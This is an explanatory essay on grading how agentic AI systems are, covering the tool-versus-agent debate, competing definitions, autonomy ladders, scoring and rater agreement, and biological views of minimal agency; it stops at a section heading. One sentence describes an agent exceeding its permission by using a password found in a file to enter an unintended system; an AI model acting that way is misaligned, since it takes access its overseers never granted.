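# Grading How Agentic an AI System Is

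## Tools, agents and degrees of agency

An AI agent is, roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal without a person directing each step. Agenticness is the degree to which a system has the properties people associate with agents. One system may run longer without help than another, plan further ahead, or change the world more directly. Many writers on AI safety and governance now score such properties separately. A system's agenticness profile is the set of its scores, and each property scored is a dimension of the profile.

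### Tool AI

An older approach classifies systems as either tools or agents. It entered AI safety through Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. Gwern traces the idea to Karnofsky's 2011 discussions with Jaan Tallinn in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky set it out at length a year later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critical review of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected a very capable AI to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and wanted to make sure the function was a good one. Karnofsky answered that capable software need not have a utility function.

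Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes it can change a setting to get another. An agent would also calculate which action maximises some parameter, given the data it has, but it would then carry out that action. A tool instead summarises the calculation for a person, along with the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software. He thought the same of a very general AI, but was less confident. People could then inspect the AI's reasoning and run experiments before anything happened, and they would have no reason to expect it to deliberately trick them.

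Several readers who replied in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, doubted that tools would stay tools. One said that people can turn a tool into an agent fairly easily, and that simple agents already existed, such as scripts that check servers and send mail, or a robot that cleans the living room. Another expected people to move towards agents for their speed, as with trading algorithms and autopilots. A third wrote a mock program that reports its plan for "peace on earth" and invites the user to press Enter; in the joke, only crickets remain two years later. A person who approves a plan without understanding it does add very little safety.

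Karnofsky's own account also included a middle ground. A tool might need to gather more data, and he suggested that people could let it skip some steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. A program that waits for approval at only some steps is partly a tool and partly an agent.

Dividing systems into tools and agents works badly even for familiar examples. A thermostat acts without asking anyone, but it doesn't compare options first. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, fits the description of an agent almost perfectly because it works out which move is most likely to win and plays it, yet it can only change a Go board. A driverless car falls into the same category, although it acts among pedestrians. A chatbot displays text that a person can use or ignore, so it counts as a tool, like Google Maps, until somebody connects the same model to a browser and it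 can place an order.

### Competing definitions of "agent"

A better definition of "agent" might fix this, and researchers have proposed many. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven from computer science. The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which includes a thermostat. That same year, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term", according to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025).

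Current definitions disagree on whether a plain chatbot is an agent. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts any prompt-and-response component as an AI agent, with or without tools, so every chatbot qualifies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires tools that let the system take actions, such as running code, which excludes chatbots without tools. Bent's stricter definition requires an agent to change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through plans of several steps, and keep some representation of its surroundings from one interaction to the next.

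Anthropic has defined agents in two ways that can conflict. Under the first definition, having tools is enough to make a system an agent. Under the second, in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent is a model that directs its own processes and tool use and does not follow a fixed script. Suppose a program passes each new invoice to a language model every night, and the model calls a tool that files the amount. This system is an agent under the first definition because it has tools, but not under the second because it follows a script. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's stress on models that direct their own processes with OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". OpenAI's definition does not specify how much independence is enough.

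This causes practical problems. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares company definitions across seven features and finds that they share only autonomy. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey seems to count them as rudimentary agents. A government office that orders "agentic capabilities" may therefore receive a chatbot marketed as an agent, or a system with more autonomy than the office realised. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI, and Singapore's official framework, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), states that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

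A shared definition of "agent" would help the buyer, but it would still put the Go program and the driverless car in the same category. Bent therefore sets minimum requirements for the word and then grades every system that meets them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems they regard as "proto-agents" as well as agents. Their choice seems better for monitoring risk, because a chatbot that already has a low score can be tracked as its owner adds tools, without anyone having to decide when it became an agent.

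### What a profile looks like

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems, including Waymo's driverless car, from 0 to 5 on autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (how much the system can change its environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is), goal complexity, and generality (the breadth of tasks it can handle).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
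|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The table scores separately the dimensions that the two boxes combined. AlphaGo and Waymo, for example, are one level apart on autonomy but three apart on efficacy. The table also shows that there is often no answer to which of two systems is more agentic. One system scores at least as high as the other on every dimension in only three of the six possible pairs. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores lower on every other dimension, so ranking the two requires first deciding how much each dimension matters.

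The two chatbots are different models, so the gap between their rows mixes the effect of tools with the effect of a better model. The scale can also give very different systems the same efficacy score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not score a thermostat, but under their rules a system with a small effect on a physical environment gets a 3 for efficacy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a browser. Other parts of their profiles would still differ, since a thermostat pursues one simple goal and does one task.

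Who would draw up a profile depends on the decision it informs. *Active Inference* (2026) quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as saying that definitions and measures of autonomy must "serve many audiences". A developer or user needs to set permissions. Anthropic says users of Claude's apps can always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. For example, they can let an agent read a calendar freely but make it ask before sending an invitation. An evaluator needs to choose tests. CSIS wants vendors to give American defence agencies "agent capability sheets", and wants the agencies to reserve their hardest testing for highly autonomous systems that touch critical infrastructure or other critical systems. A regulator needs to decide how much oversight to demand. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review at low autonomy and continuous monitoring, with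 a means of override, at high autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes "autonomy certificates" to govern how agents behave. Of these, only the permission settings are part of a working product, and users can choose them without seeing a profile.

### One model, several profiles

A profile describes a deployed system rather than a model alone. Anthropic lists four components of an agent: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment it runs in. Changing any of these can change the scores. An agent that files travel expenses can read a receipt without tools but needs them to submit it, and it can access different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and scaffold (the software that gives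 a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act). A score for "Claude" or "GPT" is therefore incomplete without a description of the deployment.

Capability, granted autonomy and exercised autonomy are easy to confuse, even for a single deployment. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best. Granted autonomy is how much the user or operator permits it to do without approval. Exercised autonomy is how much it does without human involvement, whether permitted or not.

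Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve every action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Changing that setting changes the autonomy granted to the agent but not the model's capability. An agent can also act less autonomously than it is permitted to. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. An agent can also exceed its permission, for instance by using a password it finds in a file to enter a system that nobody meant it to access.

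### What the numbers can bear

The levels in the table form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Sums and averages need an interval scale, like that of a thermometer, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. Adding up the rows above gives Waymo 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 13. But the definitions don't fix the size of the step from generality 2 (one family of related tasks) to generality 3 (several different domains). If that step is worth three units and every other step one, Claude gets 15 and Waymo stays at 14, so the ranking flips without any new information about either system.

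People still average ordinal scores. Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, then took the mean for each cluster of similar actions, cautioning that the ratings are more useful for comparison than as absolute values. Routine system monitoring averaged 8.0 and cryptocurrency trading 7.7, a gap that could easily be an artifact of the scale. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9, a difference the scale is much less likely to explain.

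Scores also depend on who gives them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo 1 for efficacy because the rules of Go confine it. They also credit it with complete mastery of its domain, and their own scheme awards a 3 for comprehensive control of a simulated environment, so a second rater could defend the higher score. The simplest check is to count how often two raters agree, but raters agree partly by luck. Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, corrects for this:

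κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 100 systems into agents and non-agents, each calls 80 of them agents, and they agree on 80 of the 100. They would be expected to agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The guide gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong agreement.

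Agreement in real ratings is often below those levels. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), human annotators reached 0.54 on Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters. Even that figure overstates their agreement, because it pools all the dimensions and is higher than the average of the kappas for each dimension. A profile should therefore report agreement for each dimension. Cohen's version also assumes that the same two raters score every item, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that almost no evaluation of AI agents meets this condition, because the judges, human or model, usually rotate.

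Raters can agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. A measurement has construct validity if it captures the property it is named after. Anthropic times how long Claude Code works before it stops and calls the result an "imperfect proxy" for autonomy. Two people timing the same turn would agree almost perfectly on its length, but a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so scores lower without being any less independent. Anthropic itself sells a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast.

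### The order of the work

Anyone building a profile can start from existing scales, such as the levels of driving automation, and from what biologists say about the simplest organisms that might count as agents. The next step is to choose the dimensions, each of which must be measured in its own way. They are goal-directedness, how far ahead a system plans, autonomy as distinct from capability, and direct impact together with underspecified tasks, in which the user leaves part of the goal or the method open. Researchers can then test whether the dimensions vary separately or rise together, and compare the profiles with actual harms. It makes sense to turn a profile into a risk score or a legal threshold, and to judge what it can support, only after these tests.

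## Earlier scales of automation and types of software agent

The designer of an agenticness profile first has to decide whether to assign each system one level on a single scale or score it separately on several axes. Engineers faced the same choice for undersea vehicles, cars and military robots long before language models could use tools. In the 1990s, computer scientists also tried sorting programs into types of agent.

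### Single ladders

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the best-known scale, a ten-level one, while studying how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. No robot could yet do such work alone, so the question was how much a computer should help the operator. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later worded the levels roughly as follows.

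| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
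| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is at about level 3 or 4. A coding agent that asks before every command is at level 5.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in how the person can stop an action, and levels 7 to 9 in what the system tells the person afterwards. Two programs that ask before every purchase are both at level 5, even if only one reports what it bought.

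MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes a five-level scale that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995. It has one level for all systems that only make suggestions and one for all systems that act without giving the person a say. These correspond roughly to levels 2 to 4 and 7 to 10 of the older scale, so a system could move from level 7 to level 10 on the older scale without changing level on the newer one.

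SAE International, an engineering body, published six levels of driving automation in 2014. They depend on who does each part of the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | One each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, on request | Limited |
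| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Any that a human driver could manage |

One number is enough here only because the parts of the job pass from driver to system in a fixed order. Systems that don't follow the order fit badly. A car that scans the road and warns a driver who does all the steering is at level 0, along with a car that has no electronics. The last column is also very coarse, since a slow shuttle on a closed campus and a taxi that crosses a city at night can both be level 4.

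Another objection is that the levels mix a program's capability with the autonomy it is granted. A developer can move a program from level 5 to level 7 or higher just by removing the approval prompt, and a reckless operator could run a very poor program at level 10. One reply is that Sheridan and Verplank's ladder only describes how a person and a computer divide the work, so the level ought to change when the permissions change. That is reasonable, but it means that a high level is not a sign of sophistication.

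The SAE instead has the manufacturer assign the level according to what it designed the system to do, so a level 4 prototype stays at level 4 while a test driver supervises it. This keeps the level stable, but it reflects the manufacturer's intent rather than a measurement.

Permission can also have its own scale. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* deals with systems in which a person and a computer pass tasks back and forth during the work. The person, the computer, or both can have the authority to start a handover. When they share it, each can suggest and approve changes. Earlier studies had found that this authority and the type of task automated separately affected performance, workload and the operator's awareness of the situation.

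### A level for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues kept the idea of levels but gave each system four instead of one, for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

A diagnostic program collects scans, marks possible tumours and suggests a diagnosis, which a doctor accepts or rejects. An infusion pump delivers a drug at a rate that a nurse worked out and typed in. The program does nearly all of the information gathering and analysis, part of the decision-making and none of the action, while the pump only carries out the action. On the ten-level ladder, the program is at level 4. The pump doesn't clearly fit any level, because at every level where the computer acts, the computer has also chosen or suggested the action.

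An experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* supports treating the functions separately. When a person and a computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either generated them alone. Someone using a single scale would probably expect joint work to fall between the manual and automatic results. Automating the choice between options reduced the operator's workload and improved situation awareness, but hardly improved performance.

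It's less clear how well such findings carry over to real workplaces. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue in which David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, questioned the assumptions behind these models. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism. They replied that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and they wanted researchers to move away from constrained, artificial tasks. This criticism applies to the four-function model as well as to single ladders.

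Parasuraman and colleagues built their model to help engineers decide what to automate. They judge a design first by its effect on the people who work with it, and then by its reliability and the consequences of bad decisions. Somebody assessing the danger of an AI agent would probably reverse that order.

### Types of software agent

None of these scales describes how a program chooses what to do. Researchers studying software agents paid more attention to that, partly because they needed to decide which programs counted as agents.

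Wooldridge and Jennings, who had warned about "agent" becoming a noise term, offered a weak and a strong notion of agency in 1995. *Active Inference* summarises the weak notion in four parts: autonomy, social ability (communicating with others), reactivity (perceiving and responding) and pro-activeness (pursuing goals rather than merely reacting). The strong notion adds properties usually reserved for humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A basic thermostat is autonomous and reactive, but it doesn't communicate or take initiative, so it doesn't meet even the weak notion.

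One problem with the strong notion is that people can describe almost anything in human terms. Wooldridge and Jennings discussed an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is an agent that passes current whenever it believes somebody wants light. Shoham considered this description coherent but useless, since everyone already has a simpler explanation of how a switch works. *Active Inference* argues that AI researchers mostly inherited the weak notion, which stresses autonomy and goals, and that this notion leaves out too much. It also argues that reactivity and pro-activeness may not be clearly separate in a system that constantly interacts with its surroundings.

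Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1996 paper *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* addressed the complaint that "agent" had come to cover almost any program. Under their definition, an agent must sense its environment and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and affect what it senses later through its actions. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next, and because it stops after each run. A thermostat barely qualifies. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot whose only sensor is a camera stops being an agent in the dark.

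Franklin and Graesser then classified the agents that met their definition. Their taxonomy first divides agents into living things, robots and computational agents, and its software branch includes programs for specific tasks, entertainment characters and computer viruses. They also labelled agents by properties such as learning, communication and the ability to move between machines. One program can have several of these properties, so the list is closer to a profile than a ranking, although each property is only marked yes or no.

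Russell and Norvig replied differently. Their definition includes thermostats, but they offered "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Their textbook instead distinguishes agents by what they use to choose an action. A single device can illustrate the types, such as a heating controller that should have a house at 20°C by 7 a.m.

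A simple reflex agent responds only to what it currently senses. A heating controller of this kind switches the boiler on below 20°C and off otherwise, so it can't prepare for the morning. A model-based reflex agent also keeps a record of what it can't currently sense. If the boiler has been running for an hour, the radiators hold enough heat to bring the room to 20°C, so the controller switches the boiler off at 19.5°C.

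A goal-based agent predicts what its actions will lead to. If a house is at 14°C and warms by two degrees an hour, a goal-based heating controller might start the boiler at 4 to reach its target temperature on time. A utility-based agent can also compare outcomes that meet the goal to different degrees. Suppose starting at 4 costs £3, while starting later costs £2 but leaves the house slightly cold until 7.30. The goal-based controller rejects the later start because it misses the target, but a utility-based controller picks it if the owner values the lost warmth at less than the £1 saved.

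A learning agent improves with experience. After a few January mornings, it has recorded that the house warms by only 1.5 degrees an hour, so it starts heating at 3. Learning is a separate property that any of the other four types can have, rather than a fifth step up. Even the simple reflex controller could learn a better switching temperature.

A controller's type is separate from the permission it needs and from what it can affect. All five controllers run the boiler without the owner's approval, which puts them at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. If the owner adds a button to confirm each start, the utility-based controller drops to level 5 but still chooses in the same way. None of the five can affect anything beyond the heating, however well it chooses.

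Russell and Norvig's types also depend on a program's internal design, which an outsider may not be able to see. A timer that starts the boiler at 4 every morning behaves just like the goal-based controller until the house falls to 10°C one night and the controller starts the boiler at 2.

### Three axes for unmanned systems

A scale based only on human involvement also ignores how hard the job is. A washing machine runs a cycle without human help, yet few people would call it highly autonomous. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) use this example in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* to explain why their working group scored robots on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from humans.

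The National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored the group, which first met in 2003. People from more than 20 government organisations attended its opening workshop. An early version by Huang, Messina and Albus (2003), in *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, still placed levels within three tiers: parts of a robot, whole robots, and systems of several robots. By 2007 the group had renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

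Each axis had its own metrics. A robot scored higher on human independence if people intervened for less of the mission and gave it broader instructions, such as a strategic goal instead of a route. At level 1, a person made the decisions and interacted with the robot for 66% to 95% of the time. At level 7, the person only set strategic goals and interacted with it for 6% to 35% of the time. Mission complexity included the number of subtasks, the uncertainty and the coordination required.

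For the environment, the group proposed dividing the number of choices open to the robot by the number of correct ones. In a flat, empty field every direction is correct, so the ratio is 1. If only two of ten routes through a pile of rubble are passable, the ratio is 5, and if none are, it is infinite. The group also added a rating for how difficult the correct route is, because a railway and a tunnel through rubble can each have only one route, which is correct, and so both score 1.

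To score a robot, an evaluator breaks its mission into subtasks, scores the smallest ones on each metric, and averages the results upwards until every axis has a score. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a reconnaissance mission on which a robot has to move to a standoff position. The subtask gets 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

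This calculation divides by the number of metrics, whereas a proper weighted average would divide by the total weight of 2.2 and give about 7.1. Dividing by the number of metrics can produce scores above the maximum, since a subtask with 10 on both metrics would get 11. The same document says elsewhere that evaluators should use only weights of 0 and 1 until the group agrees on guidelines, and with equal weights the score is 7. The differences are small, but a buyer who requires a score of at least 7.5 would accept the robot under the first calculation and reject it under the other two.

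The group had its own doubts about averaging. A robot that perceives its surroundings badly can't support complex behaviour, so the lower of two scores may describe it better than their average. Members also thought a single total was too simple, because scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence give the same total of 15 as scores of 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6.

The axes also overlapped. Every mission takes place in an environment, so a wall in a robot's path could count towards the complexity of the mission or of the environment. The group considered merging those two axes but kept them apart so that evaluators would consider both. Members also disagreed about whether a mission stays equally complex when a human does part of it.

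People at the workshops often asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot when both act without human help. They may well score the same on the independence axis, in which case only the other two axes can distinguish them. Scores on those axes are also hard to compare across machines, because a large vehicle can cross a wide ditch that stops a small one, but it can't use a narrow bridge.

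The framework also reflects the problems its designers had in mind. Huang and colleagues expected a mission's risk to grow with the gap between what the mission requires and what the robot can do. This accounts for the risk from a robot that is too weak for its job, but not from a highly capable one that does something nobody wanted.

ALFUS influenced vocabulary more than measurement. Huang (2008), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, reports that several other standards for unmanned systems had cited or adopted its terms, and the group later formed a subcommittee on performance measures at the SAE. The scoring remained unfinished in 2007, with some scales "to be defined" and no agreed weights. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page, calls ALFUS a model for combining tests rather than a test, and says its drawbacks prevent direct use. *Active Inference* groups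 it with the SAE levels as a ranking of how much a system can do without human help, which is only one of ALFUS's three axes.

### Whether to keep levels at all

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the US Department of Defense to stop debating levels of autonomy and instead consider three facets: the scope of control at each rank of command, how needs change over a mission, and the trade-offs in dividing work between people and machines. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) presented the same three facets to industry.

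People still use levels, probably because those who approve, buy or regulate systems need categories. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the practice from Sheridan and Verplank through the SAE to current levels for AI agents. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, suggest building categories from axes, and compare this with body mass index. Doctors combine height and weight into one number and apply cut-offs at 25 and 30 for "overweight" and "obese". If the cut-offs change, a doctor who has recorded both measurements can reclassify a patient, which wouldn't be possible from the label alone. This favours designing a new profile by scoring several axes first and adding levels later if a decision requires them.

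## What biology says about the simplest agents

An axis needs a lowest level, and its designer needs a reason to call a system at that level an agent. Biologists have a similar problem with cells. In the late 1950s, David Rogers of Vanderbilt University filmed a human immune cell following a bacterium that zigzagged among red blood cells, then engulfing it. The film looks like a chase, but biology has no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises, according to the John Templeton Foundation (2023), which funds scientific research.

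Pacherie (2026) writes in *Agency* that philosophers tend to take intentional human action as their standard case, which makes simpler forms of agency hard to explain. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) points out that requirements modelled on humans exclude most animals as well as machines. The paper still favours keeping some threshold for agency, because people expect different things from agents than from other things and adjust their own behaviour to match.

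### Three conditions for minimal agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) is the best-known attempt to set a low threshold for agency. It compares existing definitions, including Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's, and finds that they share the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. It turns this idea into three conditions, all of which an agent must meet.

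Individuality means that the system separates itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A robot is a slightly stronger case because its parts move together, but its designer still decided what belongs to it. If an agent's identity always depended on an observer, the observer would need another observer, and so on forever. A living cell avoids this regress because its metabolism builds its membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolism together.

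Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of the activity. Barandiaran and colleagues considered testing this by asking who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. They also considered statistical measures of influence. These have trouble with a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it, because the two bodies move in nearly the same way except for a split second at the start. Their answer was that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

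dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern their interaction. The top two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment affect each other. In the bottom equation, the agent's own state also changes some of those conditions, p, during some period T. The environment typically has no matching equation. When a diver's legs push off, for example, S changes, the ground no longer supports the diver, and gravity pulls the diver down.

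Normativity means that the interaction can go well or badly by a standard that comes from the system itself. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey gravity, a cell can fail to find food, and it falls apart if it does. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in a person's own body, but they don't count as actions because they don't serve any of the person's goals.

In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so any of them would run down alone. The network also adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help keep the network going.

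The table gives four of the cases Barandiaran and colleagues classified. The thermostat and candle flame rows extend the test to things they didn't discuss.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
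| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Candle flame | Arguably | Probably not | Arguably | Probably not |

The bacterium detects whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling as it swims. It propels itself by rotating whip-like threads called flagella, and it responds to the change in sugar by adjusting how often they reverse their rotation. As a result, it tends to end up where there is more sugar. It has no map and no record of its position. But sugar is good for it regardless of how any observer sees it, because its metabolism stops without food.

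A thermostat switches the boiler on and off, so it arguably changes the conditions of its interaction with the room. But its owner chose 20°C, and the thermostat is unharmed if the house freezes. A factory made it, and it would stay the same for years in a drawer. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside isn't a model of agency.

The candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each process would stop without the others, which is close to what the definition asks of an individual. A strong draught is even bad for the flame, in a weak sense. But the flame seems to have no way to adjust when it is about to go out. Someone could object that the hot air rising from it pulls in fresh oxygen, which helps to keep it alight. Whether this counts as changing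 the conditions of the interaction depends on what is treated as a condition and what as an ordinary variable, and Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this choice is often up to the modeller. The definition therefore doesn't settle the case of the flame as clearly as it settles that of the bacterium.

They also held that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the interdependent processes could be habits or patterns of brain activity as well as chemical reactions.

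### Grades of agency

The three conditions separate agents from non-agents, but other writers have been more interested in how agents differ. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett graded creatures into four types by how they arrive at good behaviour. The example of a poisonous berry can illustrate these types.

A Darwinian creature has fixed behaviour. If its genes make it eat a poisonous berry, it dies, and natural selection favours creatures with other genes. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries things and repeats what brings rewards, so it gets sick once and then avoids the berry. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests options in an inner model of the world before acting. It might avoid the berry because it resembles one that made it sick. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory,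 also uses tools from its culture, especially words, so it can learn from a warning without getting sick first.

Each type adds an ability to the type below it, but machines don't have to acquire the abilities in this order. A language model has its culture's words from the start, but once its developer has fixed its weights, it doesn't carry lessons from one conversation to the next unless somebody gives it a memory. Even a rat, as a Skinnerian creature, has that kind of memory. A designer who used Dennett's ladder as a single axis would therefore have trouble placing a language model on it.

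Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies apes and children, proposed four stages in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), based on how animals control their own behaviour. Goal-directed agents, such as lizards, pursue goals flexibly and can hold back from acting. Intentional agents, such as squirrels, also compare possible plans before choosing one. Rational agents, such as great apes, reflect on their own decisions and understand something about causes. Socially normative agents, meaning humans, form joint goals and hold one another to shared standards. Bacteria fall well below his lowest stage because they respond to stimuli but don't make flexible decisions in his sense. This includes the bacterium that meets all three conditions in *Defining Agency*.

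In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin measures the size of a system's goals by its "cognitive light cone", the boundary around the most distant events, in space and time, that the system can measure and tries to regulate. A tick has a small one because it senses only what is next to it and has little memory or foresight. A dog remembers much more, but Levin thinks nobody could get it to care about events two weeks ahead or several miles away. A person can work on problems decades or continents away.

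Levin calls homeostasis, keeping some quantity within a range, the "atom" of this hierarchy. A cell that keeps its chemistry stable has a tiny goal. A delay between sensing and acting gives it a simple memory, which it can use to anticipate changes. A swimming bacterium has such a memory because it has to compare the current sugar concentration with the concentration a moment ago.

Levin describes cancer as a shrinking of a cell's light cone in both space and time. Healthy cells exchange electrical signals and together maintain a body for up to about a century. A cancer cell loses contact with its neighbours and pursues only its own growth, which may kill the body, and the cell with it, within a year. Levin predicted that disrupting communication between cells would be enough to cause this change, and he reports experiments in which changing the voltage of certain cells made pigment cells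 in genetically normal tadpoles turn cancerous. This is good evidence that electrical signals matter, but weaker evidence that cells have goals, since a biologist could describe the same result purely in terms of signals.

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* distinguishes an agent's light cone, which is the extent of its goals, from the range of physical states it can get into. A trading program might move prices on another continent while aiming only at today's profit, and a chatbot can write about the death of the Sun without trying to do anything about it. Levin's boundary depends on what a system tries to regulate, so a designer who used it would first need evidence of the system's goals. Levin calls the measure "semi-quantitative" and gives no formula for turning a light cone into a score.

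In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) later added a more practical scale, persuadability, which ranks systems by the best way to change their behaviour. Changing what a mechanical clock does means altering its parts. An engineer can change the set point of a simple homeostatic circuit without knowing how the circuit reaches it. A trainer can reward or punish an animal, and a person may respond to an argument. Levin sees no sharp line anywhere on this scale and wants experiments to decide where a system belongs, whether it evolved or somebody built it. He also warns against going too far, such as by attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat.

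The philosopher Samir Okasha has warned that biologists use "agent" for several purposes. In *The Concept of Agent in Biology*, he separates two reasons for calling organisms agents. One is to say what sets organisms apart from other biological things, such as genes. The other is to predict evolved behaviour, for example by asking what a bird would do if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible. Such a prediction can succeed even if the bird has no such aim, so its success doesn't show that the bird is an agent in any deeper sense. Okasha also distinguishes several meanings of the word, from a minimal one that covers very simple organisms to one that requires beliefs and desires.

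His warning explains much of the disagreement over the bacterium. Barandiaran and colleagues ask what makes something an agent at all, Tomasello traces the evolution of decision-making, and Levin looks for the model that best predicts and controls a system. A single scale that combined their accounts, rising from bacteria to lizards to Popperian creatures, would rank answers to different questions.

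### The self-maintenance objection to AI agents

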